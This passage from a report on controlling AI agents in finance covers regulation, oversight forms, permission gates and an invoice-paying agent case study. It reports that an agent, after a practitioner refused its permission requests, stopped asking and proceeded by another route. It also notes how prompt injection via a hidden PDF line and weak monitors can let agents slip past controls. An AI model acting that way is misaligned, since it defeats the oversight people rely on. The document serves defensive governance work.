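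A firm can make an agent high-risk by using it for a new purpose. Suppose the insurer buys a general office agent and someone in human resources starts using it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a firm that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider. The insurer would then have to meet the design and documentation duties that normally fall on the developer.

#### Human oversight

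Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
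- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last requirement is more demanding for an agent than for a credit-scoring system. If an agent stops after changing a supplier's bank details but before recording why, it has halted, but not necessarily in a safe state. The power to "reverse" an output is also harder to exercise when the output is an action. A lender can disregard a score, but it may not be able to take back a rejection letter that an agent has sent.

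Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act covers, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. A financial firm can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes.

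#### Records and dates

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, follow the system after its release and monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers respectively to retain the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

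None of these four articles applies yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. After that, breaches of these duties can cost a firm up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

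High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Developers update agents often, so most firms should not count on this exemption for long.

### EU law that already applies

#### Automated decisions about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest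 the decision.

The GDPR protects only natural persons. These include self-employed builders and every customer with a claim, but not the insurer's larger suppliers, which are companies. If the insurer let the agent reject customers' claims as well as pay suppliers, Article 22 would probably apply to the rejections.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person reviews it. The EU's data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and they do not count rubber-stamping as review.

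Article 22 can also apply to systems that only advise. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A firm therefore cannot assume that it avoids the rule by having a person give final approval, because courts look at who really decides rather than whether the software advises or executes.

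#### Digital resilience and BaFin

The most important EU law for the invoice agent is probably the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms since January 2025. DORA does not mention AI agents, but it covers these firms' information and communication technology in general, so it applies to an agent whether or not the use is high-risk under the AI Act.

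DORA has provisions relevant to all four parts of controllability. Under Article 9, firms must limit access to their systems and data to what legitimate and approved functions require. An invoice agent with an administrator's login would be hard to reconcile with this rule, however accurate the agent was. Article 9 also requires network connections that a firm can cut instantly to stop a problem from spreading. Article 10 requires ways to detect anomalous activity promptly. Articles 11 and 12 cover response, backup and recovery, but only for systems and data, not payments.

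BaFin, the German financial supervisor, enforces DORA for German firms. In December 2025 it published guidance on managing the technology risks of using AI, covering AI systems from development through daily operation to retirement. The guidance explains how to apply DORA's existing duties to these systems. It is not binding and adds no new duties, but a German insurer that ignored it would need another convincing way to show that it complied with DORA.

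In July 2026, BaFin also received powers to oversee AI in the financial sector under the AI Act. The Act gives this task to financial supervisors where firms use high-risk AI in direct connection with financial services. The main duties BaFin will enforce for credit scoring and life and health insurance begin to apply well over a year later.

In August 2025, the European insurance authority EIOPA issued an opinion on AI governance to national supervisors. It covers insurers' AI systems that are neither banned nor high-risk under the AI Act, which would include the invoice agent. EIOPA expects insurers to apply existing insurance law to these systems in proportion to their risk, including through record-keeping and human oversight. The opinion creates no new duties, but it makes clear that uses outside the high-risk list still need some governance.

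### The United States

The United States has no federal law on how financial firms must control agents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, covered agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's existing rules bind its members. Rule 3110 requires them to maintain a system for supervising their business, whatever technology they use.

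FINRA's concerns include agents that act without human approval, agents that exceed the authority their user intended, and chains of steps that are hard to trace afterwards. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to put a person in the loop, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict its behaviour. These points fairly closely match the first two parts of controllability, limiting and observing. FINRA says much less about undoing an action.

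In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a faulty model. They expected the new version to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies described as novel and rapidly evolving. It therefore covers a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not an AI agent that acts on its scores.

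Banks still need controls on their agents despite the exclusion, because the general duty to operate safely and soundly still applies, as do the agencies' expectations on security and outside suppliers. But the document that banks would normally consult does not explain how American supervisors think a bank should validate an agent.

### Singapore, the United Kingdom and securities regulators

Singapore has gone further than most countries in writing guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, and organisations in any sector can use it. It recommends assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls and helping users act responsibly.

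The framework treats reversibility as part of the initial risk assessment. An agent that can only read data, or whose actions can be undone, is a better candidate for autonomy than one that makes payments that cannot be reversed. Organisations should restrict an agent's tools and data, give it its own identity, require human approval at important points and prepare a way to take it offline. For the insurer, this supports letting the agent read and match invoices before letting it pay them.

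The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The proposal covers all financial institutions and applies to AI agents. It would have firms keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls such as testing, monitoring and human oversight. Firms would have 12 months to prepare. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses how risky the firm is.

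The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies its general rules to AI agents rather than special ones. Firms must deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and under the senior managers regime a named executive can be personally accountable for a failure in their area. A firm cannot avoid either duty by blaming an agent. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on 1 December, supplements these rules with examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervisory work and from firms' trials in its AI Lab.

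UK data protection law now differs from the EU's. Since February 2026, amendments made by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 have allowed organisations to make significant automated decisions in a wider range of cases, with tighter limits where sensitive data are involved. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The legal test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", so rubber-stamping is as weak a defence under UK law as under EU law.

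The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, wrote its May 2026 toolkit for supervisors, and it binds neither them nor firms. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the toolkit reports that some authorities are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems. This matters to firms because a supervisor with such tools could examine far more of an agent's records than an inspector reading samples, but only if the firm had kept those records in a usable form.

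### How long firms must keep logs

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for an agent that handles money. If an auditor finds in December that the invoice agent paid a fraudster in March, a firm that keeps logs for only six months has already deleted the relevant ones. The Act directs financial institutions to keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law requires, so that law's longer retention periods can apply.

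| Rule | Who and what it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI; automatic logs | At least 6 months, once the rules apply |
| EU anti-money-laundering law | Banks, life insurers and others; customer checks and transactions | Generally 5 years after the relationship or one-off transaction ends |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission, Rule 17a-4 | Brokers; business communications | At least 3 years |
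| The same rule | Brokers; core records such as ledgers | At least 6 years |
| FINRA Rule 4511 | Brokers; records required by FINRA that have no other set period | At least 6 years |

Except for the AI Act, these rules apply to types of record, not to agents. A message that an agent sends to a brokerage customer is a business communication like any other. It is less clear whether the rules cover the agent's reasoning before it sent the message, and a firm might conclude that it can lawfully delete that reasoning. It could then prove what the agent did, but perhaps not why.

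The GDPR forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need, so keeping everything forever is not safe either. It sets no fixed number of years, so the firm has to justify the period it chooses. The invoice agent takes 20,000 steps a day, or five million in a year of 250 working days. If only two of the 20 steps on each invoice change anything, the insurer could keep those 500,000 records a year for as long as it keeps its accounts and delete most of the others sooner. It should consider its audit cycle when choosing the shorter period.

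### How specific the rules should be

The FSB took comments on its draft from 10 June to 22 July 2026, and banks, insurers, trade associations, standards groups and individuals responded. They disagreed more about how detailed the instructions to firms should be than about which risks matter.

The financial industry generally wants principles that each firm applies in proportion to its risks. In its response, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) argued for such practices and against prescriptive rules. JPMorgan Chase likewise proposed records whose detail depends on the use case. The same rule may not suit every firm. A €5,000 payment limit may suit the insurer, but it would send almost every payment at a corporate bank to a person. Detailed rules also become outdated quickly when the technology changes every few months, and firms may comply with an outdated rule while missing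 a new risk.

Critics, including several individuals and Better Markets, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, want duties that can be tested. Their strongest evidence is the draft's wording, in which approval applies to transactions "above a certain value". An insurer could set that value at €1 million, never receive an invoice that large and still claim to have an approval control. A supervisor could call the threshold unreasonable, but could not point to a figure that the insurer had breached.

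Devin, who responded as an individual with experience in regulated financial services, thought the draft covered the main risks well enough. He raised a narrower question, whether the final text should specify what evidence a firm needs so that others can verify and reconstruct a decision made with AI. This would avoid much of the industry's objection, because the firm would still choose its own limits and would only have to prove that they work.

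In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities for waiting to see how AI developed. It called on the Financial Conduct Authority to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how its consumer protection and accountability rules apply to AI.

The FSB made concessions to both sides in its final text. Clear triggers for approval are easier to test than a list of possible checkpoints, while the practices remain voluntary and proportionate, and the FSB removed the label JPMorgan Chase disliked. A supervisor could test a firm's rule that "the agent must ask before changing any bank account", even though the FSB never prescribed that trigger.

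DORA suggests that compliance with a binding law can be tested even if the law does not set the same number for every firm. An inspector can ask a firm to cut a connection and watch what happens, although DORA does not prescribe a network design. A similar duty for agents might require a firm to show, for any payment in the past year, which rule allowed it and who had authorised that rule. The insurer and the corporate bank could both meet this duty with very different limits. It would cost small firms proportionately more, because they would need much the same record-keeping software for fewer payments. There is therefore a good case for applying it only to agents that can move money or make changes that are hard to reverse.

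### The instruments compared

The table matches the main provisions to the four parts of controllability. Most of the instruments deal more with limiting and observing an agent than with correcting what it has done. Their provisions on correction mostly cover data and decisions rather than payments.

| Instrument and status in December 2026 | Limit | Observe | Stop | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
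| FSB sound practices: voluntary, final since October | Least privilege; approval triggers | Agent identifiers; records of key steps | Kill switch (June draft) | Appeals; return to earlier settings (June draft) |
| EU AI Act: law, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Oversight suited to the system's autonomy | Automatic logs; monitoring | Stop button leading to a safe state | Power to override or reverse output |
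| GDPR, Article 22: law in force | Restricts solely automated decisions with significant effects | Information about the logic used, under related articles | Human intervention | Right to contest |
| DORA: law in force, with non-binding BaFin guidance | Access only for approved functions | Detection of anomalies | Connections that the firm can sever instantly | Backup and recovery of systems and data |
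| FINRA 2026 report: guidance alongside binding rules | Restrictions on agent behaviour | Monitoring of access; tracking of actions | Human in the loop | No specific advice |
| US bank model-risk guidance: revised April 2026 | Excludes agents | Excludes agents | Excludes agents | Excludes agents |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework: voluntary | Restricted tools and data | Agent identity; monitoring | Way of taking the agent offline | Reversibility assessed in advance |
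| MAS guidelines: proposed November 2025 | Controls in proportion to risk | AI inventory; monitoring | Through human oversight | Through human oversight |
| UK data protection law: in force, amended February 2026 | Tighter limits for sensitive data | Information about the decision | Human intervention | Right to contest |
| UK financial rules: in force, not specific to agents | Firm decides; senior manager accountable | Firm must monitor customer outcomes | Firm decides | Firm must act on poor outcomes and may owe redress |
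| IOSCO toolkit: for supervisors, final since May 2026 | No duties on firms | Some authorities are trying AI that assesses AI | No duties on firms | No duties on firms |

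## Choosing which steps to hand over and how closely to watch them

These rules mostly leave each firm to decide what its agents may do alone. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, argues that an agent's capabilities are only part of that decision. Banks also have to settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. An organisation can work through the decision in this order:

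1. List the agents in use, including those that staff adopted without asking.
2. Split each process into steps.
3. Rate each step by the harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, how fast the harm would grow and how easily someone would notice.
4. Choose a form of oversight for each step.
5. Name the person who answers for it.

### Listing the agents

An organisation cannot limit an agent it does not know about. A claims handler at the insurer might connect a browser agent to her work mailbox to chase garages for missing invoices, and tell nobody. The FSB's June draft calls such unsanctioned use "shadow AI" and recommends that firms monitor, prevent and remedy it. The insurer could look for it in expense claims for AI subscriptions and in the list of outside programs that staff have given access to their email accounts. It should also ask staff, and promise not to punish anyone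 who admits to it.

According to the draft, some large banks keep their AI inventory in dedicated software, while some banks with fewer uses use a spreadsheet. An entry may cover the purpose, the approved and prohibited uses, the underlying model, the data, the other systems involved and the people responsible. For agents, banks have added an identifier, the tools the agent can access and its guardrails. Where several departments reuse the same agent, some banks also record its permitted uses and known risks once, for the agent itself.

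The list of tools is probably the most useful entry, because it shows what an agent could do as well as what it is for. The claims handler's agent only writes reminders, but with full access to her mailbox it could also delete all her messages.

### Splitting and rating the steps

"Paying invoices" is too broad to assess as a single task, but the invoice agent's 20 steps are too many to assess one by one. A workable approach is to divide the task wherever the possible harm changes, usually where the agent goes from reading to changing something or from a familiar case to a new one. Paying a known supplier and paying a new one are therefore separate steps, although the agent makes the same kind of tool call for both.

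The harm rating should reflect the worst plausible error rather than the average one. Reversibility depends on whether someone can restore the earlier state, and how much money and effort that would take. Speed refers to how much damage builds up before a person could react. For the last rating, it helps to write down who would notice an error and when, such as "the supplier, after a month", rather than just "medium".

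Adding the four ratings into one score is misleading, because a good rating on one can hide a terrible rating on another. For example, staff may notice a wrong payment immediately but be unable to recover the money. A simple rule works better. If an error could be both severe and hard to reverse, a person approves the step first. If such steps are too frequent for people to approve, the organisation has to reduce the possible harm, such as by capping payment amounts, or keep the step away from the agent. If staff would catch errors early enough to repair them, the agent can act alone and staff can check afterwards.

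### Four forms of oversight

The FSB's draft describes several forms of oversight, which firms can combine.

With a human in the loop, a person approves every decision before it takes effect. This works when accuracy matters more than speed and there are few enough decisions to review carefully. It fails when reviewers have so many decisions that they approve them without checking, or when they have nothing independent to check them against. For example, a clerk who compares a new account number only with the forged invoice it came from will find that the two match.

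With a human on the loop, the agent acts on its own and a person intervenes periodically or when alerted. The draft's example is a chatbot that answers routine enquiries and alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated. This suits frequent steps where staff can still fix errors after an alert. The weak point is the alert. If it depends on the agent reporting low confidence, an agent that is confidently wrong will not trigger it.

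A human in command decides how much autonomy the agent has, sets its limits and manages its overall effect, but does not follow individual actions. The FSB intends this form of oversight for highly autonomous systems such as agents. Every agent needs somebody in this role, but the role is enough by itself only where enforced limits keep the worst outcome tolerable. It fails if the work changes and nobody updates the limits.

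In AI-assisted monitoring, which the FSB calls "AI-in-the-loop", software monitors the agent and alerts people, who then respond. Firms may need this when agents take more steps than staff can follow. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same errors as the agent. Staff also learn to ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

Reuters reported that the final text calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses, so a firm would find it hard to defend using the same form of oversight for every step.

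### Comparison with a scale of autonomy

Researchers have graded automation since Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sets out five levels for AI agents, each named after the role left to the user. The last column of the table gives the FSB form closest to each level, though the matches are approximate.

| Level and user's role | How the work is divided | Nearest FSB form |
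|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user directs every action and the agent acts on command | Closer control than human-in-the-loop |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can take over at any point | Human-in-the-loop, if the user checks everything |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop |
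| 4. Approver | The agent involves the user after a failure, in a high-risk state or when it needs approval | Human-on-the-loop, with approval of some actions |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read logs and use an emergency off switch | Human-on-the-loop at its loosest |

Level 4 is easy to misread because most actions go ahead without approval, even though the user is called an "approver". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the level more narrowly, with the user needed only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve. An agent that had accepted a forged invoice as genuine would meet no obstacle, so it would not consult the user. Because "level 4" alone could mean either arrangement, a contract or policy should list the events that require approval.

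Human-in-command is the job of choosing the level, so it has no level of its own. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the scale for that purpose when rating agents that organisations build themselves, with stricter governance at higher levels. But a single level is too coarse for the insurer's agent, which could reasonably work at level 5 when reading invoices and at level 2 when changing a supplier's record.

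### The invoice agent, step by step

| Step | Possible harm | Can anyone reverse it? | Speed | Who would notice | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an invoice | None directly, but later steps rely on it | Yes, until payment | Two invoices a minute | Software, at once, if totals or account numbers disagree | AI-assisted monitoring |
| Matching it to an order | Payment for work nobody ordered | Yes, until payment | Two invoices a minute | Software, if amounts differ; otherwise the budget holder, at month end | Human-on-the-loop, with alerts for mismatches |
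| Changing a supplier's bank details | All later payments go to the wrong account | The record, yes; the payments, often not | Begins with the next payment and continues | The supplier, after weeks | Human-in-the-loop |
| Paying a known supplier | A wrong or duplicate amount, €4,000 on average | Usually, because the supplier can refund it | Up to 1,000 payments a day | The supplier or an accounts check, within weeks | Human-on-the-loop, with a payment limit and random checks |
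| Paying a new supplier | Payment to a fraudster | Often not | Complete within minutes | Possibly nobody, because a fictitious supplier never complains | Human-in-the-loop for the first payment |

One bad change to a supplier's bank details redirects every payment that follows, even though the change itself moves no money and can look like clerical work. Suppose a garage sends 20 invoices a month and complains after a month without money. By then the insurer has lost €80,000, compared with €4,000 for a typical wrong payment. Checking the payments would not catch this, because each one matches the supplier record.

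People also have time to check these changes. If five suppliers change their details each day and a clerk spends ten minutes telephoning each one, the calls take 50 minutes, whereas reviewing every payment takes 50 hours. An hour of calls covers six changes, with up to €480,000 at stake if all the suppliers are like the garage, while an hour of payment review covers 20 payments worth €80,000. The advantage of checking changes is probably larger than this, because fraudsters concentrate on bank details. The clerk must use a telephone number already on file, since a forger will have put a false one on the invoice.

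This check also makes it reasonable to let the agent pay known suppliers. If the account is genuine, an overpayment goes to a real business that wants to keep the insurer as a customer.

### Naming the person who answers for it

The FSB's draft recommends that firms document who is responsible at each stage of an AI system's life and train those people for that stage. After deployment, staff who did not design or develop the system should monitor it, so that nobody checks their own work. Even where machines do most of the monitoring, the firm and its individuals remain accountable.

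The head of accounts payable is the natural choice to be responsible for the invoice agent, because they already answer for wrong payments. A committee would be a poor choice because it is hard to reach at short notice, such as late on a Friday. The named person needs the authority to suspend the agent without asking anyone, and a deputy with the same authority. The clerk who approves changes to bank details is responsible for making the calls properly, while the head of accounts payable is responsible for ensuring that one clerk has enough time to make them.

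### How people decide in practice

People may watch an agent more or less closely than the written procedure requires. In two studies from 2026, researchers asked software practitioners about this, as they were among the first to use agents heavily at work.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits and instructions beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it run. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had split the work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly.

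The developers found it hard to review code they had not written, so they took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed the code. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know, because they could not judge its work there. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The equivalent at the insurer would be for a clerk to approve a law firm's invoice after handling only garage bills.

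For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents adjusted their attention to the risk. About 77% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo an action, and some relied on backups to recover from mistakes.

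Trust and time pressure reduced this care. About a third of respondents had become less careful about requests over time, and a similar share watched less closely once an agent had proved reliable. About 21% approved requests by default. One interviewee, describing a job due in three hours, said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

Both studies use small samples of volunteers and rely on self-reports, in which people probably overstate their diligence. Developers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, so their habits may be too relaxed for overseeing payments. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect people in other occupations to find oversight harder because they understand agents less well.

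The insurer should therefore fix the amount of checking in advance instead of leaving it to a clerk's judgement. When invoices pile up at the end of the month, payments should wait longer rather than be checked less. Reviewers also need a way to reject what the agent is trying to achieve, not just a single action. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. Similarly, if a clerk rejects a change to a garage's bank details, the invoice agent might enter the garage as a new supplier with the fraudster's account.

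### When to widen or narrow autonomy

A long run without incident, the usual argument for giving an agent more freedom, is weaker evidence than it sounds. By the same formula that gave the 300,000 test payments, known as the rule of three, the failure rate after $n$ clean runs could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, that is about 0.3%. The invoice agent makes 1,000 payments a day, so after one clean day its true average could still be about three bad payments a day.

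The insurer can decide what failure rate it would accept for a step and work out how many runs without a failure it needs. The rates below are invented for the example. A clerk checks a random 100 cases a day for the first two steps, and all five changes to bank details.

| Step | Acceptable failure rate | Clean checks needed | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an invoice to an order | 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
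| Paying a known supplier | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| Changing bank details | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 24 years |

No realistic track record could justify letting the agent change bank details on its own. If the insurer wants to automate that step, it has to reduce the harm a wrong change could cause, for example by holding all payments to a changed account until the supplier has confirmed the new details.

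The rule also assumes that every failure is noticed. If the checks catch only a share $c$ of failures, the bound rises to $3/(nc)$. If a reviewer catches half of them, 1,000 apparently clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, since they may reflect fatigue. For the same reason, 1,000 approvals by a tired clerk do not establish that 1,000 runs were clean. The rule also doesn't cover rare conditions that never arose during the runs, or fraud that nobody has yet attempted.

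To justify giving the agent more autonomy, the insurer needs a record of independent checks on the same step, with the same model, tools and kinds of invoice. One failure among the 3,000 checked payments would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.10% to about 0.16%, and the insurer would need about 4,700 checks in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 0.10%. Even with a good record, the insurer should make one change at a time, perhaps letting the agent pay known suppliers up to €1,000 before raising the limit to €5,000. The random checks should continue after each change, because otherwise the record stops growing just as the risk increases.

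Narrowing an agent's autonomy should need much less evidence than widening it. The FSB's draft suggests that firms define triggers for moving between forms of oversight, based on performance or on users' requests. For the invoice agent, one payment outside its task should be enough to bring back human approval while someone investigates. A new model version should restart the count of clean runs, and steps that depend on a reviewer should pause when that person is absent. Any clerk should be able to narrow the agent's autonomy at once, but only the head of accounts payable should be able to widen it again.

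## Limiting what an agent can do

An organisation can instruct an agent not to take an action, or it can block the action with a permission limit, which software outside the model enforces. Suppose the insurer writes "never change bank details without approval" into the invoice agent's instructions. The model will usually comply, but it may misread the instruction, lose track of it during a long task or give more weight to a hidden line in a PDF. If the supplier database rejects every change from the agent's account, the change fails even when the model makes one of these mistakes.

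Commercial agents use both permission limits and written instructions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. In 16 of them users could set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during the work, and 14 accepted written rules. These rules are often plain-language files that the model interprets, and the researchers consider them little better than a promise from the agent. That is slightly harsh, because models follow most instructions, and some instructions, such as "choose the more plausible of two orders", cannot be expressed as permission limits. But instructions are unsuitable where even one failure would be unacceptable.

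### Identity and credentials

Each agent needs its own account. If the invoice agent logs in with a clerk's account, the payment system records its actions as the clerk's, and the insurer cannot restrict the agent without also restricting the clerk.

Under least privilege, the agent's new account starts with no access. To read invoices, the agent needs access to one mailbox folder, without the right to delete or send. To pay them, it needs permission to create payments from one bank account against existing orders. After a month of supervised work, staff can review the permissions and remove any that the agent never used, except those for rare but foreseeable cases.

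The account also needs a credential, such as a password or digital key, to prove which agent is calling. A thief can use a stolen permanent key until somebody notices and cancels it, whereas a short-lived credential expires on its own. At the start of a batch, the software around the agent requests access from a credential service, which issues a signed token containing the agent's identity, the permitted actions and an expiry time, perhaps 15 minutes later. The payment system checks the signature and expiry time on every request. The surrounding software should attach the token itself and keep it out of the text that the model sees, so that the model cannot reveal it.

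### Rules for each tool call

Account permissions are usually coarse. For example, they determine whether the agent can make payments, but not which ones. To control individual actions, the insurer needs a program between the agent and its tools that examines each tool call and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person.

The order of the checks matters. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that applies refusals first, then automatic permissions, and sends whatever is left to a person. Suppose the invoice agent asks to pay a garage €4,200:

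1. The program looks for a reason to refuse. It compares the account number with the supplier record, checks that nobody has already paid the invoice, and checks that the payment would not exceed a limit on totals. One failure ends the matter.
2. It looks for a rule that permits the payment automatically. The garage is a known supplier, the invoice matches an approved order and the amount is below €5,000, so the payment goes out.
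3. If no such rule had applied, the payment would have waited for a clerk.

A payment of €7,500 to the same garage would pass the first check but not qualify for automatic permission, so it would go to the clerk. The first check would stop a payment of €4,200 to an account that differs from the record. If the program checked permissions first, it might allow that payment because the amount is small. The risk-based triggers for human approval that Reuters reported from the FSB's final text belong in the third step.

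The program that checks an agent's payment requests has to look up the facts itself. If it relies on a field in the request that marks the supplier as known, a misled agent can approve its own payments.

The insurer must also decide how to handle requests that no rule covers. Huang and Zhou's gate refers them to a person, while a stricter design blocks them. A clerk knows how to judge unusual payments but not unfamiliar tools, so the insurer could sensibly refer the payments and block the tools.

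### Bounds on amounts and rates

The program also needs limits on totals, but a ceiling on all payments in a day is a weak one. The insurer pays €4 million on an average day and more on a busy one, so the ceiling would have to be perhaps €5.5 million. A faulty agent could misdirect all of an average day's payments without reaching it.

Bounds work much better on a small group of risky payments. Five suppliers change their bank details each day, so about 25 accounts will have changed within the past five working days. If each receives one average payment a day, together they receive €100,000 a day. A ceiling of €150,000 a day on recently changed accounts would rarely delay a genuine payment, and it would limit daily losses from forged changes to under 4% of the €4 million paid each day.

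The rate at which an agent can act needs limits over short periods as well as long ones. The agent normally makes about two payments a minute, but a runaway program or a thief with a stolen token could send hundreds. If the limits are ten payments a minute and €5,000 per payment, no more than €50,000 can leave in the first minute. The count must include payments still in progress, because otherwise fifty simultaneous requests could all be checked against the same unused allowance and go through.

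### Separating duties

Accountants have long assigned the jobs of adding suppliers and paying them to different people, so that one dishonest employee cannot invent a supplier and send it money. The same division works for agents. The insurer can replace its single invoice agent with three: a reading agent that extracts the supplier number, amount and order number from each invoice, a records agent that prepares changes to supplier records, and a payment agent.

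| Request | Refuse | Allow automatically | Refer to a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Records and payment agents | Reading agent, for invoices in the queue | Never |
| Change a supplier's postal address | Reading and payment agents | Records agent, after saving the old address | Never |
| Change a telephone number or bank details | Reading and payment agents | Never | Records agent, every time |
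| Add a supplier | Reading and payment agents | Never | Records agent, every time |
| Make a payment | Reading and records agents; payment agent if the account differs from the record, the invoice is already paid or a total would exceed its limit | Payment agent, to a known supplier, for a matched order, up to €5,000 | Payment agent, for a first payment or more than €5,000 |
| Anything else, including sending email, deleting records and editing these rules | All three agents | Never | Never |

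No agent in the table can both change bank details and pay. Splitting these tasks between two human clerks also provides two independent judgements, but two agents built on the same model may well fall for the same trick. The division therefore protects the insurer only through permissions, and it fails if one agent can get another to do what it isn't permitted to do itself. The payment agent should accept only invoices that the matching software has placed in its queue, whatever message the reading agent sends.

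#### A rule of thumb for dividing agents

Simon Willison, a software developer, warned in June 2025 against what he called the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a means of sending data out, all in one agent. Meta published a broader version that October, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following:

- input from sources that nobody has vetted
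- access to sensitive data or systems
- the ability to change something or communicate with the outside.

An attacker needs a way in, something worth taking and a way to act on it. If a task would give an attacker all three, a person should supervise it.

The original invoice agent read text from outsiders, had access to supplier records and could make payments. After the division, the reading agent handles outsiders' text but cannot access supplier records or make payments. The payment agent can do both but never reads an invoice. The records agent is an awkward case because a new account number comes from an outsider even when the agent receives only the number, so a clerk approves every change of account number.

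An agent with only two of the three capabilities can still be dangerous. One that reads strangers' email and can delete files could do a lot of damage without seeing anything confidential. The rule also concerns attacks rather than mistakes. It would not stop the payment agent from sending €42,000 instead of €4,200, but the €5,000 limit would.

### Networks and sub-agents

Rules on tool calls cover only what an agent does through those calls. An agent that can write and run its own code may contact an outside website without using any tool that the rule program recognises. The insurer should therefore run its agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted access to files and networks. The payment agent needs to reach the supplier records, the payment queue and the payment system, so the network can block every other connection.

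Huang and Zhou recommend nesting the limits on an agent, starting with the sandbox and moving outward to files, networks, request rates and a budget, so that an outer limit contains damage that an inner one fails to stop. They add that tighter limits also make an agent less capable. The list of addresses the agent may contact needs particular care, because an attacker could use a general file-sharing service on it to take data out.

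Some agents start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. A sub-agent should receive only the permissions it needs for its part, and none that its parent lacks. Its credential should expire no later than the parent's. If it acts for a particular employee, it should also be unable to do anything that employee cannot do. Otherwise, a junior clerk could use a powerful agent to read files she isn't allowed to open.

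### Progent: rules that tighten by themselves

Writing rules by hand is practical for an agent that processes invoices, because it follows the same few steps every day. It is much harder for an office assistant that might book a flight and reconcile a budget on the same day. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the rules for each task and ordinary software enforces them.

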